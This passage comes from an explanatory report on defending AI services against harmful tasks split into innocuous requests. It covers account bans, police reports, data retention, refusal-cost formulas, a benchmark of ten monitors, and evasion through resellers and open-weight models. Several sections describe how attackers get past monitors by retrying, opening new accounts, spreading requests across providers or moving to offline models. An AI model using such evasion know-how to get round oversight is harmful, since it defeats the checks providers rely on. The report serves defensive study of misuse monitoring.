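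| Response | What the user learns | What an attacker can still do | Cost to an innocent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | That this request caused trouble | Look for the missing piece elsewhere | One lost answer |
| Watch the account | Nothing yet | Collect more answers | Some loss of privacy |
| Suspend the account | That the provider suspects them | Open another account | Loss of the service, perhaps in the middle of a job |
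| Report to the police | Possibly nothing until the police arrive | Continue, unless the provider also suspends the account | An investigation or an arrest |

The monitor that Brown and colleagues built only refuses requests. This is fairly cautious, because a group of similar requests may include some from unrelated people, and suspending every account in the group could punish customers whose requests only resembled an attacker's. But an attacker who is refused one request keeps all the earlier answers and the other accounts.

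Monitoring a suspicious account instead of blocking it immediately can reveal related accounts, just as allowing a suspicious pharmacy sale can lead police to a drug laboratory. Waiting is more likely to be worthwhile if the harm comes from combining answers, since an incomplete set may be useless. The provider can answer the early requests and refuse the last one. But it doesn't know how many answers the attacker needs or has obtained from other models, so the attacker may complete the set before the provider steps in.

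Account suspension is common. Anthropic (2025) lists warnings, suspensions and permanent bans among its possible responses on its Transparency Hub. It reports banning about 690,000 accounts from January to June 2025 and receiving about 35,000 appeals in the same period, roughly one for every twenty bans. The low appeal rate doesn't show that the other bans were correct, because people may find it easier to open a new account than to write an appeal, whether they were banned by mistake or for criminal use.

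OpenAI also combines automated detection with human reviewers, according to Gizmodo. It has caught users this way, including an organised crime network, reportedly based in Cambodia, that was trying to use AI to work more efficiently.

### Reports to the police

Providers have reported some users to the police, but the best-known cases involve threats of violence rather than split tasks. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts (Van Dort, 2026, *Closing the Reporting Gap*). OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Lior, 2026, *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*).

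O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. The company had found no "credible and imminent planning", which it then required before reporting an account. It had since relaxed that standard because a user may plan violence without discussing the target, the means and the timing with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account.

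The change also matters for split misuse, because a provider that reports users only when the whole plan appears in one place will never report someone who divides the plan among conversations. With a looser standard, the provider would report more of these people, but also more users who have no plan at all.

The ban also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found a second account that its system for detecting returning offenders had missed. O'Leary promised to improve that system and set up a direct contact with the Canadian police.

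Anthropic has since reported at least two users. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both cases from press accounts. On a Friday in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and meant to use it on Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic banned his account and told the San Francisco police on Tuesday morning. He said he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him by early September.

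About six weeks after the man's messages, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office and later wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, employees read them, and the company told the authorities. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that she now faces a second-degree felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

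Brinsa criticizes Anthropic for not publishing what threshold it uses, who decides, or how quickly they must act. He doesn't argue that the company should have kept quiet. If Anthropic published the threshold, users would know when to expect a report, but a careful attacker would also know what to leave out.

American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they discover. Anthropic compares uploaded images with known abuse images so it can report matches to NCMEC, the national clearing house. This works well with single files because one match is enough to justify a report. A company can't compile a similar list for split tasks, because the pieces are things that ordinary people ask for.

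American banks and European shops that sell explosive precursors must report suspicious customers, but AI companies seem to have no such general duty. Canada is considering a limited step toward one. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, chatbots would have to interrupt a conversation with a user who expressed an intention to hurt someone and direct that user to human help. A new regulator would also issue guidelines on when to notify the national police about content that may signal a deadly or seriously harmful act. These rules would cover someone who reveals a violent intention, but probably not a fraudster who asks for a cover letter.

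A stricter reporting duty could overwhelm the police with reports. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* argues that companies would report ambiguous remarks to protect themselves, leaving the police to find out what the users meant. In the earlier example with 100 campaigns, a provider that forwarded every alarm would send the police 14,700 false reports and 66 true ones.

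The same article points out that the police knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's mental-health crises and the guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the chats, which the police did not have. The best argument for reporting in difficult cases is that the police can sometimes combine a weak signal with information the provider will never have. This works only if they have time to look, and the Norwegian security service didn't follow up a customs tip about Breivik that arrived on a much shorter list.

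### Monitoring without keeping the data

A stateful monitor needs some record of earlier requests, but there may be none if the customer has a *zero data retention* agreement. Under these agreements, which many businesses pay for, the provider deletes the customer's requests and the model's answers once it has processed them. Hospitals, banks and law firms have reason to want this because they handle confidential information.

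OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately, although some serious risks may show only across several. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns of misuse across related interactions while keeping zero retention. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI was still testing it with early customers.

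According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company retains data from its strongest models for 30 days because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. The document lists six such models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and zero retention is not normally available for them. Automated systems review the stored data by default. Customers who already have zero retention can keep it with older models.

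Retention has exceptions even for the strongest models. Anthropic is temporarily offering zero retention to some businesses that use Fable for internal work. Filters still check this traffic as it arrives, but nobody can later compare requests from different days. Anthropic can withdraw the exception if a customer misuses it.

The exception is supposed to last until customers can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic began introducing in the autumn of 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that a customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Members of a financial security group that includes the largest American banks helped work out the system's requirements. They wanted to know who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could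 access, and when a human could look.

Although requests are normally encrypted on their way to the provider, a monitor can still read them because the provider's computers have to decrypt them before the model can answer. Storing requests for the monitor while keeping the company's employees from reading them is harder. A provider could run the model and the monitor in sealed hardware that outputs only a warning. Staff would then have to decide what to do about a customer without reading the conversations, or ask the customer to share them.

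Separate storage makes it harder to compare requests from different customers. If ten companies each keep their own records and keys, a monitor inside one company's cloud can combine only the requests from that company's staff. To find a task spread over all ten, the monitors would have to share data outside those clouds, such as the vectors and suspicion scores that Brown and colleagues use. A bank that won't let its conversations leave its cloud may not want to share a numerical summary of them either.

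## How much protection costs ordinary users when accounts cannot be linked

Even a provider that kept every customer's requests in one place and understood each of them perfectly wouldn't know who receives the answers. Without knowing that, it can stop misuse split into small pieces only by also refusing some honest people, and Sun and colleagues calculated how many.

### Two situations with the same log

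Ruth's three questions about the rival supermarket could reach the AI assistant from three different accounts. The log would be the same whether Ruth had opened all three accounts or they belonged to a builder, a job hunter and a lorry driver who would never see one another's answers.

To prove that no monitor can tell these situations apart, Sun and colleagues follow the same monitor through both. If it uses chance, they give it the same random numbers each time. The first request is the same in both situations, so the monitor makes the same decision. The history before the second request is then also the same, so the second decision matches too, as does the third. If the monitor allows all three requests, Ruth gets her report and the three strangers get only what they asked for. If it refuses one, it has either stopped Ruth or annoyed a stranger, and nobody can tell which from the log.

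A more sophisticated monitor has the same problem. The provider can calculate suspicion scores, write summaries or inspect draft answers, but these all come from the same requests and add no new evidence. A payment card shared by the three accounts would be new evidence, but it would let the provider link them, which this case rules out.

In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on whether a model can write answers that help only honest people, for simple games between an attacker and a defender. In one game, treasure lies in one of two places and each player searches one of them. If only one player picks the right place, that player takes all the treasure. Otherwise they share it equally. Without advice, each gets half on average. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, her average share rises to three quarters. If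 both players can read the advice, it falls back to half.

Mattsson and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of such games, if public advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, an attacker with at least as much computing power can use it to work out his. Less complete advice can be an exception, as in another game where revealing only some of the facts raises the defender's average to three quarters. These games are far simpler than conversations with a chatbot, but the suggested remedies are familiar. A provider can vet its users or make it expensive to pass for a good one.

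### The fewest honest requests to refuse

A *look-alike* is an honest request for the same piece of work that an attacker needs. If nine lorry drivers ask about widened roads on the same day as Ruth, the provider receives ten requests and can't tell which is hers. Refusing all ten is certain to stop Ruth but also turns away nine drivers. Refusing one at random stops her one time in ten and turns away 0.9 drivers on average, so the protection and the number of drivers turned away both fall to a tenth.

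Ruth needs all three answers, so the provider only has to refuse one of them. It should choose the piece with the fewest look-alikes. Let D be the number of look-alikes for the cheapest piece of each task, added up over all tasks, and let B be the number that the provider refuses on average. If everyone makes only one attempt, the lowest attack success rate the provider can achieve is

max(0, 1 − B/D)

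An attack succeeds if one person or group obtains every piece of a task. The formula gives the rate for the least protected task.

Sun and colleagues first apply this to their 91 tasks, with one look-alike for each of the 365 pieces. The piece with the fewest look-alikes in each task then has one, so D = 91.

| Look-alikes refused, on average | Share of all 365 | Lowest possible attack success |
|---|---|---|
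| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 3.65 | 1% | 96% |
| 45.5 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 91 | 24.9% | 0% |

The provider would achieve these results by tossing a weighted coin once. If it landed heads, the provider would refuse every request for the chosen piece of every task. Otherwise it would refuse nobody. No real company would run a service this way, but no other rule can do better under the same assumptions.

For the 11,393 look-alikes that the researchers collected, D = 1,998, so full protection means refusing 17.5 per cent of them. That is less than 24.9 per cent because some pieces are now less popular than others and the provider can choose to refuse those. If it refuses only 1 per cent, or about 114 look-alikes, attacks on the least protected task still succeed at least 94 per cent of the time. Growth in traffic doesn't change these percentages if every piece becomes more popular at the same rate.

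### Second and later attempts

Many people try again after a refusal, whether or not they are honest. If everyone makes up to R attempts at a piece, the lowest attack success rate is

1 − β / (d(R − (R − 1)β))

or zero if this is negative. Here β is the share of look-alike requests that the provider refuses, counting repeat attempts, and d is the share of honest jobs that it would have to turn away completely to protect every task. With d = 0.0506 and β = 1 per cent, attack success is at least 80 per cent when people make one attempt and 99 per cent when they make sixteen.

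For example, with 10,000 honest jobs and one attempt at each, the provider can turn away 100 jobs and stay within its 1 per cent allowance. With sixteen attempts, it has to refuse the same person sixteen times to keep a piece from them. Turning away six jobs then takes about 100 refusals, nearly the whole allowance, and refusing so few jobs gives very little protection.

The result depends on whether the provider counts refused requests or people who never get an answer. If it counts people, the number of attempts drops out of the formula, which becomes 1 − f/d, where f is the share of honest jobs turned away completely. At f = 1 per cent, attack success is at least 80 per cent whether people try once or sixteen times. With sixteen attempts, however, the 100 people who never get an answer receive 1,600 refusals between them.

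Repeated attempts are a more serious problem for real monitors, which may block one request and allow another for the same thing. Suppose a task has four pieces and each request for a piece has an independent 50 per cent chance of getting through. Someone who tries once for each piece completes the task with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. With two attempts at each piece, the probability rises to 32 per cent, and with five it rises to 88 per cent.

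The provider doesn't find out whether a refusal stopped Ruth or a lorry driver, so it can't use refusals to correct the monitor either.

### Customers the provider recognises

How much protection burdens honest people depends greatly on the accounts they use. In the worst case, each honest job arrives through a new account, as the attacker's requests do. Full protection against a single attempt then means losing 17.54 per cent of the look-alikes, as before.

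In the best case that Sun and colleagues consider, all the honest requests for one piece come from a stable group that the provider can recognise, such as the staff of one haulage company. The provider can refuse the first request from an unfamiliar group and allow the rest. It does this for one piece of each task, so it refuses 91 of the 11,393 look-alikes, or 0.80 per cent. The requests are worded identically in both cases.

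The researchers also randomly divided the honest requests among groups in 800 different ways. When the provider could refuse 1 per cent of look-alikes, the median attack success was 80 per cent, and nine tenths of the results lay between 36 and 91 per cent. Nobody outside the providers knows which of these groupings is most like real traffic.

### The test of ten policies

Sun and colleagues then tested whether real monitors could approach these limits. They began with 500 invented programming tasks in cybersecurity, which they ran only on isolated computers, and kept nine for developing the method. They found that a model could complete 262 of the other 491 in pieces. From these, they chose the 91 for which every piece had at least ten look-alikes. Each look-alike had to produce an answer that passed the same automatic tests as the attacker's version.

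The limits on false blocks were 1 per cent of look-alikes and 0.5 per cent of unrelated requests. Most of the unrelated requests came from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Each monitor's settings were chosen on separate data, so some monitors exceeded the 1 per cent limit when the test began. The table gives results for one attempt, first on 21 of the 91 tasks and then on 23 other tasks of kinds that were new to every monitor.

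| Policy | Attack success, 21 tasks (%) | Look-alikes refused (%) | Attack success, 23 new tasks (%) | Look-alikes refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Word patterns in one request | 94.6 | 1.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian, a filter for single requests | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
| Comparison with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
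| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
| Three other stateful monitors | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Perfect knowledge of what each request provides | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

No policy met both limits and reliably stopped attacks. The best policy that met both on the first set of tasks lowered attack success by only 2.4 percentage points. On the new tasks, the same monitor stopped nearly all attacks but refused almost two thirds of the look-alikes.

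The policy in the last row had exact information about which piece each request would supply and kept one list for all accounts, yet it had to refuse 22 per cent of the look-alikes. With hindsight, 17 per cent would have been enough, but the policy had to decide on each request before later ones arrived. When it kept a separate list for each account, it refused nobody and every attack succeeded, because no account ever held a complete set of pieces. In a further calculation, an imaginary monitor with information about who would combine the answers would have stopped every attack without refusing any look-alikes.

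Five of the eight scoring methods could recognise relevant requests, ranking a request for a registered piece above an unrelated one about 97 to 99 per cent of the time. But when the researchers tried 1,381 settings on the new tasks, the typical monitor refused the attacker's requests only 1.03 times as often as it refused the look-alikes.

Both monitors did well in a separate check of whether the test could detect a working defence. The word-pattern monitor held attack success to 9 per cent, and the monitor that matched requests to known pieces held it to zero. But with one more attempt allowed, both figures rose to about 99 per cent.

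### Doubts about the test

The weakest part of the test is the set of look-alikes. A model wrote them, and every one opened with the same 162 characters, followed by background text. Four of the monitors read only the first 400 characters of a request, so they never reached the question in all but 3 of the 2,491 look-alikes. Their results are poor evidence about a monitor that reads the whole request. These four monitors also used a small language model as judge. Sun and colleagues later removed the background text and found that the monitors' scores could no longer separate the attacker's original requests from the look-alikes much better than chance. That supports their theory, but they didn't repeat the whole comparison in the table.

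None of this affects the formulas or the policy with perfect knowledge, which didn't depend on reading anything. The formulas assume that, given everything the provider can see, the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the matching ones. Real attackers are often less careful than that requires. Anthropic, for example, linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The formulas are too pessimistic for such a customer.

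The choice of tasks also favoured the attacker. Nearly half of the 491 candidates failed when the researchers tried to complete them in pieces with no defence, and the 91 tasks all came from those that succeeded. An attack success rate of 100 per cent therefore covers only tasks already known to work in pieces. The researchers also assumed that no two tasks need the same piece. If 80 per cent of pieces were shared between tasks, one refusal could block more than one task, and full protection would mean refusing 13.4 per cent of look-alikes instead of 17.5 per cent.

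The monitors in the test decided before the model answered. A provider can also check the answer and remove part of it, which might make the rest useless to an attacker. But it then has to hold back the text until the check finishes or risk releasing the useful part first. Checking answers could reduce what each account obtains, but it wouldn't show who was collecting the answers.

### Why other monitors did better

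The monitor that groups similar requests across accounts caught about two thirds of attack campaigns in its own test. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among ordinary programming and web use rather than among honest requests for the same pieces. They also counted a campaign as caught after a single refusal, whereas Sun and colleagues ask whether the attacker eventually obtained everything.

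Related requests can reveal an attack. Six people spent two months trying to defeat Brown and colleagues' monitor and produced more than 100,000 attacks. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Repeated attempts can therefore help a provider that notices them. They add no evidence in the formulas, which assume an ideal provider that already understands every request.

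In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to bring the pieces together another way, by training a small model to recognise requests that serve the same goal even when their subjects differ. For each new request, the model searches a store of earlier ones for the closest matches, and a second model judges the group. The researchers tested this by hiding pieces of split tasks among 50,000 real user queries. The closest match came from the same task 96 per cent of the time, but this fell to 77 per cent when they added similar requests from other tasks.

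Harmful tasks were harder still. In the most difficult version, the five search methods found a correct closest match for 51 to 62 per cent of harmful pieces, against 88 to 96 per cent of harmless ones. Liao and colleagues warn that their method may combine unrelated people's requests into something that looks harmful, as with the builder, the job hunter and the lorry driver. A search can find that three requests fit together, but it can't establish that one person sent them.

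### Who bears the cost

Look-alikes may be a tiny part of a provider's traffic, so refusing a quarter of them may affect few harmless requests overall. In one version of the test, they made up 0.061 per cent of harmless requests, or 610 per million. Refusing 25.5 per cent of them would turn away about 155 requests per million, or 0.016 per cent of the total. If look-alikes made up 5 per cent of harmless traffic, as they did in another version, the provider would refuse about 12,700 per million.

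Sun and colleagues prefer to measure the burden on ordinary users by counting only harmless traffic that resembles an attack, because including unrelated traffic makes the burden look smaller without stopping any more attacks. A provider deciding whether to adopt a safeguard will reasonably want to know its effect on both similar traffic and all traffic. OpenAI, for example, temporarily limits access to some of its models when signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity pass certain thresholds, and it expects this to affect only a small portion of traffic. Those limits can still affect a large part of an individual security researcher's work.

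In 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions rerouted to a less capable model. This affected many biologists, and Anthropic knew that most of the people rerouted would be harmless. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut the rerouting by about 85 per cent, mainly by letting through everyday questions about health and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

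Anthropic was guarding against dangerous single requests as well as split ones, so its figures don't measure how much stopping split requests alone would burden ordinary users. They do suggest which false blocks a better filter can remove. A filter can learn to tell a blood test question from a weapons developer's request, but a vaccine researcher's request may well look like a weapons developer's. Anthropic says that in risky cybersecurity work, legitimate and harmful use differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, so it gives verified security users different safeguards.

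Answering with a weaker model burdens honest users less than refusing does, but it protects against misuse split into small pieces only if the weaker model can't supply the missing piece.

### Fewer attempts and costlier accounts

Neither formula includes a customer's total usage, so an ordinary usage cap doesn't change the result. A threshold can still help by limiting how often someone may retry after a refusal, or by making new accounts expensive enough that most honest requests come from customers the provider already recognises.

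The table applies the formula for repeated attempts to the three values of d given above, with 1 per cent of look-alike requests refused.

| Attempts at each piece | All honest users are new (d = 0.1754) | Middle case (d = 0.0506) | Honest users are in stable groups (d = 0.0080) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 2 | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 16 | 99.6% | 99% | 92% |

The provider needs to recognise honest users as well as limit attempts, because the limit achieves little when all honest users are new. Recognising them also achieves little if anyone can try sixteen times. The provider can't limit attempts per person if people can start again with another account, so the limit depends on the price of an account or on a check that links the new account to the old one.

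Accounts would have to be expensive to deter attackers. In the test on new kinds of tasks, the average attack used 3.45 accounts with no defence and 5.42 against the monitor that refused the most look-alikes. At an illustrative $100 per account, that would cost an attacker about $345 to $542, which might deter a bored teenager but not a criminal who expects to steal thousands.

Some honest newcomers would be refused too. In the arrangement that refuses the fewest look-alikes, 0.80 per cent, every refusal falls on a group that the provider hasn't seen before. A driver who has just bought his first lorry might have his first question refused, while a haulage company that has been a customer for years would be unaffected. The provider could offer the driver an identity check instead, but that would help the provider only if the check made further accounts harder to get.

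## Other providers, resellers and open-weight models

Instead of opening another account with a provider that refuses them, a person can try a different company, buy access from a reseller, or download an open-weight model and use it without an account. American methamphetamine makers had similar choices when states restricted cold medicine, an ingredient in the drug. Smurfs, who bought small amounts of the medicine for them, shopped across state lines, and eventually most of the drug came from Mexico.

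### Separate companies with separate records

Suppose Ruth asks Claude about building permits, ChatGPT about job advertisements and Gemini about widened roads. Even if each company understood every request it received, it would have only one of her three questions. Checking for duplicate accounts wouldn't help, because she has only one account with each company.

Pharmacies had the same problem until the NPLEx log began adding up each person's purchases at every participating shop. AI companies have no such log, and one would be harder to build. Pharmacies in different towns scan the same identity card, whereas an AI account may have only an email address and a payment card. Pharmacies also need to record only what someone bought and how much. A shared log of token counts might hamper a company that was copying a model, but it would miss Ruth's three questions unless it also included what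 people asked.

The information AI companies share is mostly about customers they have already caught. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was passing technical indicators of distillation campaigns to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. These indicators are typically details that many fraudulent accounts have in common, such as an internet address. In some cases other companies had noticed the same customers behaving the same way on their own platforms, which helped Anthropic identify them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, also have an agreement to share information about threats.

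Suppose a group uses five providers, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of catching it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

If the companies keep their findings to themselves, the group will usually lose access to only one model. If they share indicators, it could lose access to all five, as long as it left the same traces everywhere. But one company has to notice something first, and a provider that receives a single harmless-looking piece may have almost no chance of doing so. Sharing would also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly flagged a programmer, the others might refuse to sell her access too.

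Rivals who agree on which customers to refuse risk breaking competition law, so exchanging evidence and deciding separately is safer for the companies than keeping a joint blacklist. Privacy law is a bigger obstacle to a full shared log of conversations. Under the EU's data protection rules, a company needs a legal basis for passing on personal data. Preventing fraud can be one, but pooling everybody's conversations in case a few belong to a split task would be much harder to justify.

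American banks have more legal protection, because a 2001 law shields them from liability when they tell one another about suspected money laundering. A 2015 law exempted companies from antitrust rules when they exchanged information about cybersecurity threats, as long as they removed personal details they knew to be irrelevant. The 2015 law suits a hacking campaign better than a set of dishonest job applications. Congress wrote it to expire in 2025 and has since extended it only for short periods.

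### Customers behind another company's account

Suppose Ines runs an app that answers tenants' questions about their leases. The app forwards questions from its 3,000 users to an AI provider through one account. The provider can read the questions but can't tell which ones come from the same tenant.

Ines can help by giving each user a code and attaching it to their requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers do this. The provider can then compare one user's requests without learning who the user is, and can ask Ines to block that user instead of closing her whole account. This relies on Ines being honest, since a reseller could make up codes to hide its customers. Someone who uses two apps would also have two unrelated codes.

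Some intermediaries sell access to models from many developers. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how a biologist used one of them, OpenRouter, to put the same question to Anthropic's models and four open-weight ones, at a total cost of $4.59. If Ruth used such a service for her three questions, it would be better placed than any of the model developers to notice that the questions fit together. Such a service is the nearest thing to a shared log, though it handles only its own customers' traffic and may have promised not to store it.

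Unauthorised resellers don't want to help developers detect misuse. Anthropic says the reseller networks that served Chinese AI companies spread their traffic across third-party cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own API. When someone buys access to a model from a cloud company, that company has the customer's payment details and may also hold the requests. A developer without access to those records can't compare them with its own, so the two companies may each see only part of a campaign.

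Providers mostly control intermediaries by contract. They can forbid resale, make an app's owner responsible for its users, and close the account if either rule is broken. These terms work on Ines, who would lose her business if she lost her account, but not on a reseller with thousands of spare accounts. The identity rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed for cloud companies in 2024 would also have required them to ensure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities. But the rule concerned rented computers and might not cover someone who resells only a model's answers.

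### How far open-weight models are behind

With an open-weight model, there may be no company that can count or read users' requests. The better open-weight models are, the more this weakens the controls on other models.

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding an older provider-run model that scores about as well as the best new open-weight one, then counting the months between their release dates. The most recent estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI tracks general ability on its *Open-weight models* page, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the group's figure for cybersecurity.

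Two government bodies have tested the models themselves. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Estimate | Date | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
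| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |

The estimates use different tests and models, so the table doesn't show a clear trend. The gap also depends on the type of task. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Open models may therefore be further behind on long tasks, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

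Measuring the gap in months also hides sudden jumps in capability. In April 2026 two provider-run models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, improved so much in cybersecurity that AISI wouldn't predict whether open models would match them on the same schedule. In September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable open models had arrived. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but Barry's estimate of the lag for GLM-5.3 is only a little longer than the five months they describe.

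There seems to be no estimate in months of the gap in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right. In the comparison that cost $4.59, an expert in molecular biology graded reports on an ordinary laboratory technique. Two of the open models scored 85 per cent at their best settings and Claude Opus 5 scored 75 per cent, while the newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question graded by one judge can't establish how large the gap is, but the results do show why an honest researcher might switch to an open model.

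Copying may be narrowing the gap. Anthropic says that Chinese companies' progress depends significantly on abilities they extracted from American models, and that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original safeguards. In February it accused several companies of copying, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, which publish some of the strongest open models, and by September it had added Zhipu. Nobody has measured how much of their progress came from copying. If much of it did, limits on bulk use could protect the provider's own model and also delay the open models that make other limits easier to avoid.

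### What controls on stronger models protect

An attacker has no need to split a task that an open-weight model can do alone. Splitting is useful for the tasks that only provider-run models can do. In the hacking exercises that Brown and colleagues used, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b succeeded only when it could delegate parts to GPT-5.2, and its success rate was then 37 to 40 per cent. Perfect controls on GPT-5.2 would have prevented all of those successes.

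Keeping people away from GPT-5.2 probably achieves little now. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall and level with a slightly newer model in cybersecurity. An attacker could give the same parts to GLM-5.2, which has no usage limit. Brown and colleagues didn't test that combination, so we don't know how many exercises it would solve.

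Controls on a provider-run model can restrict access to a dangerous ability only until open models gain it too, which happens roughly three to seven months later on the estimates above. The effect of the 1995 American action against methamphetamine precursor suppliers lasted longer, with arrests taking about 18 months to recover.

A few months can still help if defenders use them well. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they have the repaired version. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

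Lambert (2026) wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October 2026. He took reports of strain on emergency teams as a sign that the system was working, but expected the rise in newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. If so, defenders will still be repairing old flaws when the next open model appears.

### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

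In late September and early October 2026, a hacker used AI to help steal data from several South Korean financial firms. The security company CrowdStrike linked the campaign to servers it identified (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). Those servers contained configuration files and records of the hacker's AI sessions (Coker, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, 2026).

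The hacker mainly used ARTEX, a free, open-source tool for testing computer systems by attacking them, and ran it chiefly on a DeepSeek model. The hacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. Because Claude Code can work with other companies' models, the hacker's use of it doesn't show that Claude helped with the break-ins. CrowdStrike did find that the hacker had asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data. In another session, the hacker requested a CV for a job as a security researcher, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026).

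A usage limit at Anthropic would hardly have affected this campaign. The tool that found the weaknesses didn't need Claude, and a CV and a question about marketplaces take only a few requests. At best, Anthropic could have noticed the question about stolen data and investigated the account. The hacker may just have picked whatever model was cheap or convenient for each job, and nothing suggests that they used several to hide the purpose of the work.

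Neither Coker nor The Korea Times says whether the hacker ran the Chinese models on their own machines or sent requests to a company. A company could have monitored the requests, but it would still have had to recognise an attack in work that security professionals also do lawfully.

In *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Moon (2026) that AI had supplied all the skills the inexperienced hacker needed, but he also blamed the firms' poor security. The hacker got in through supporting systems, including one for loan brokers and one for employees, that were less protected than the main banking systems. Regulators have confirmed incidents at 16 firms, affecting about 100,000 people, though it isn't clear how many of the incidents this hacker caused. Better testing of the supporting systems might have stopped the attacks whichever model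 the hacker used.

North Korea's Kimsuky hacking group seems to have gone further in avoiding providers. The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) reports that the South Korean security firm Genians found the group running language models offline. No AI company could have counted the group's requests to those models. OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) adds that the group used its local tools to analyse stolen data and improve its deceptive emails.

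### Controls on models that anyone can download

A developer can withdraw a provider-run model or repair its safeguards after release. It can't recall copies of an open-weight model, so it has to make most of its decisions before release.

A developer can test what an open-weight model could do if someone misused it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained versions of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking before releasing the model in August 2025. Those versions still did worse than o3, which OpenAI runs itself and considered below its threshold for high risk. This test is more useful than counting refusals, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. But if a developer compares its model with what is already available, the standard gets easier to meet each time a competitor releases something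 stronger.

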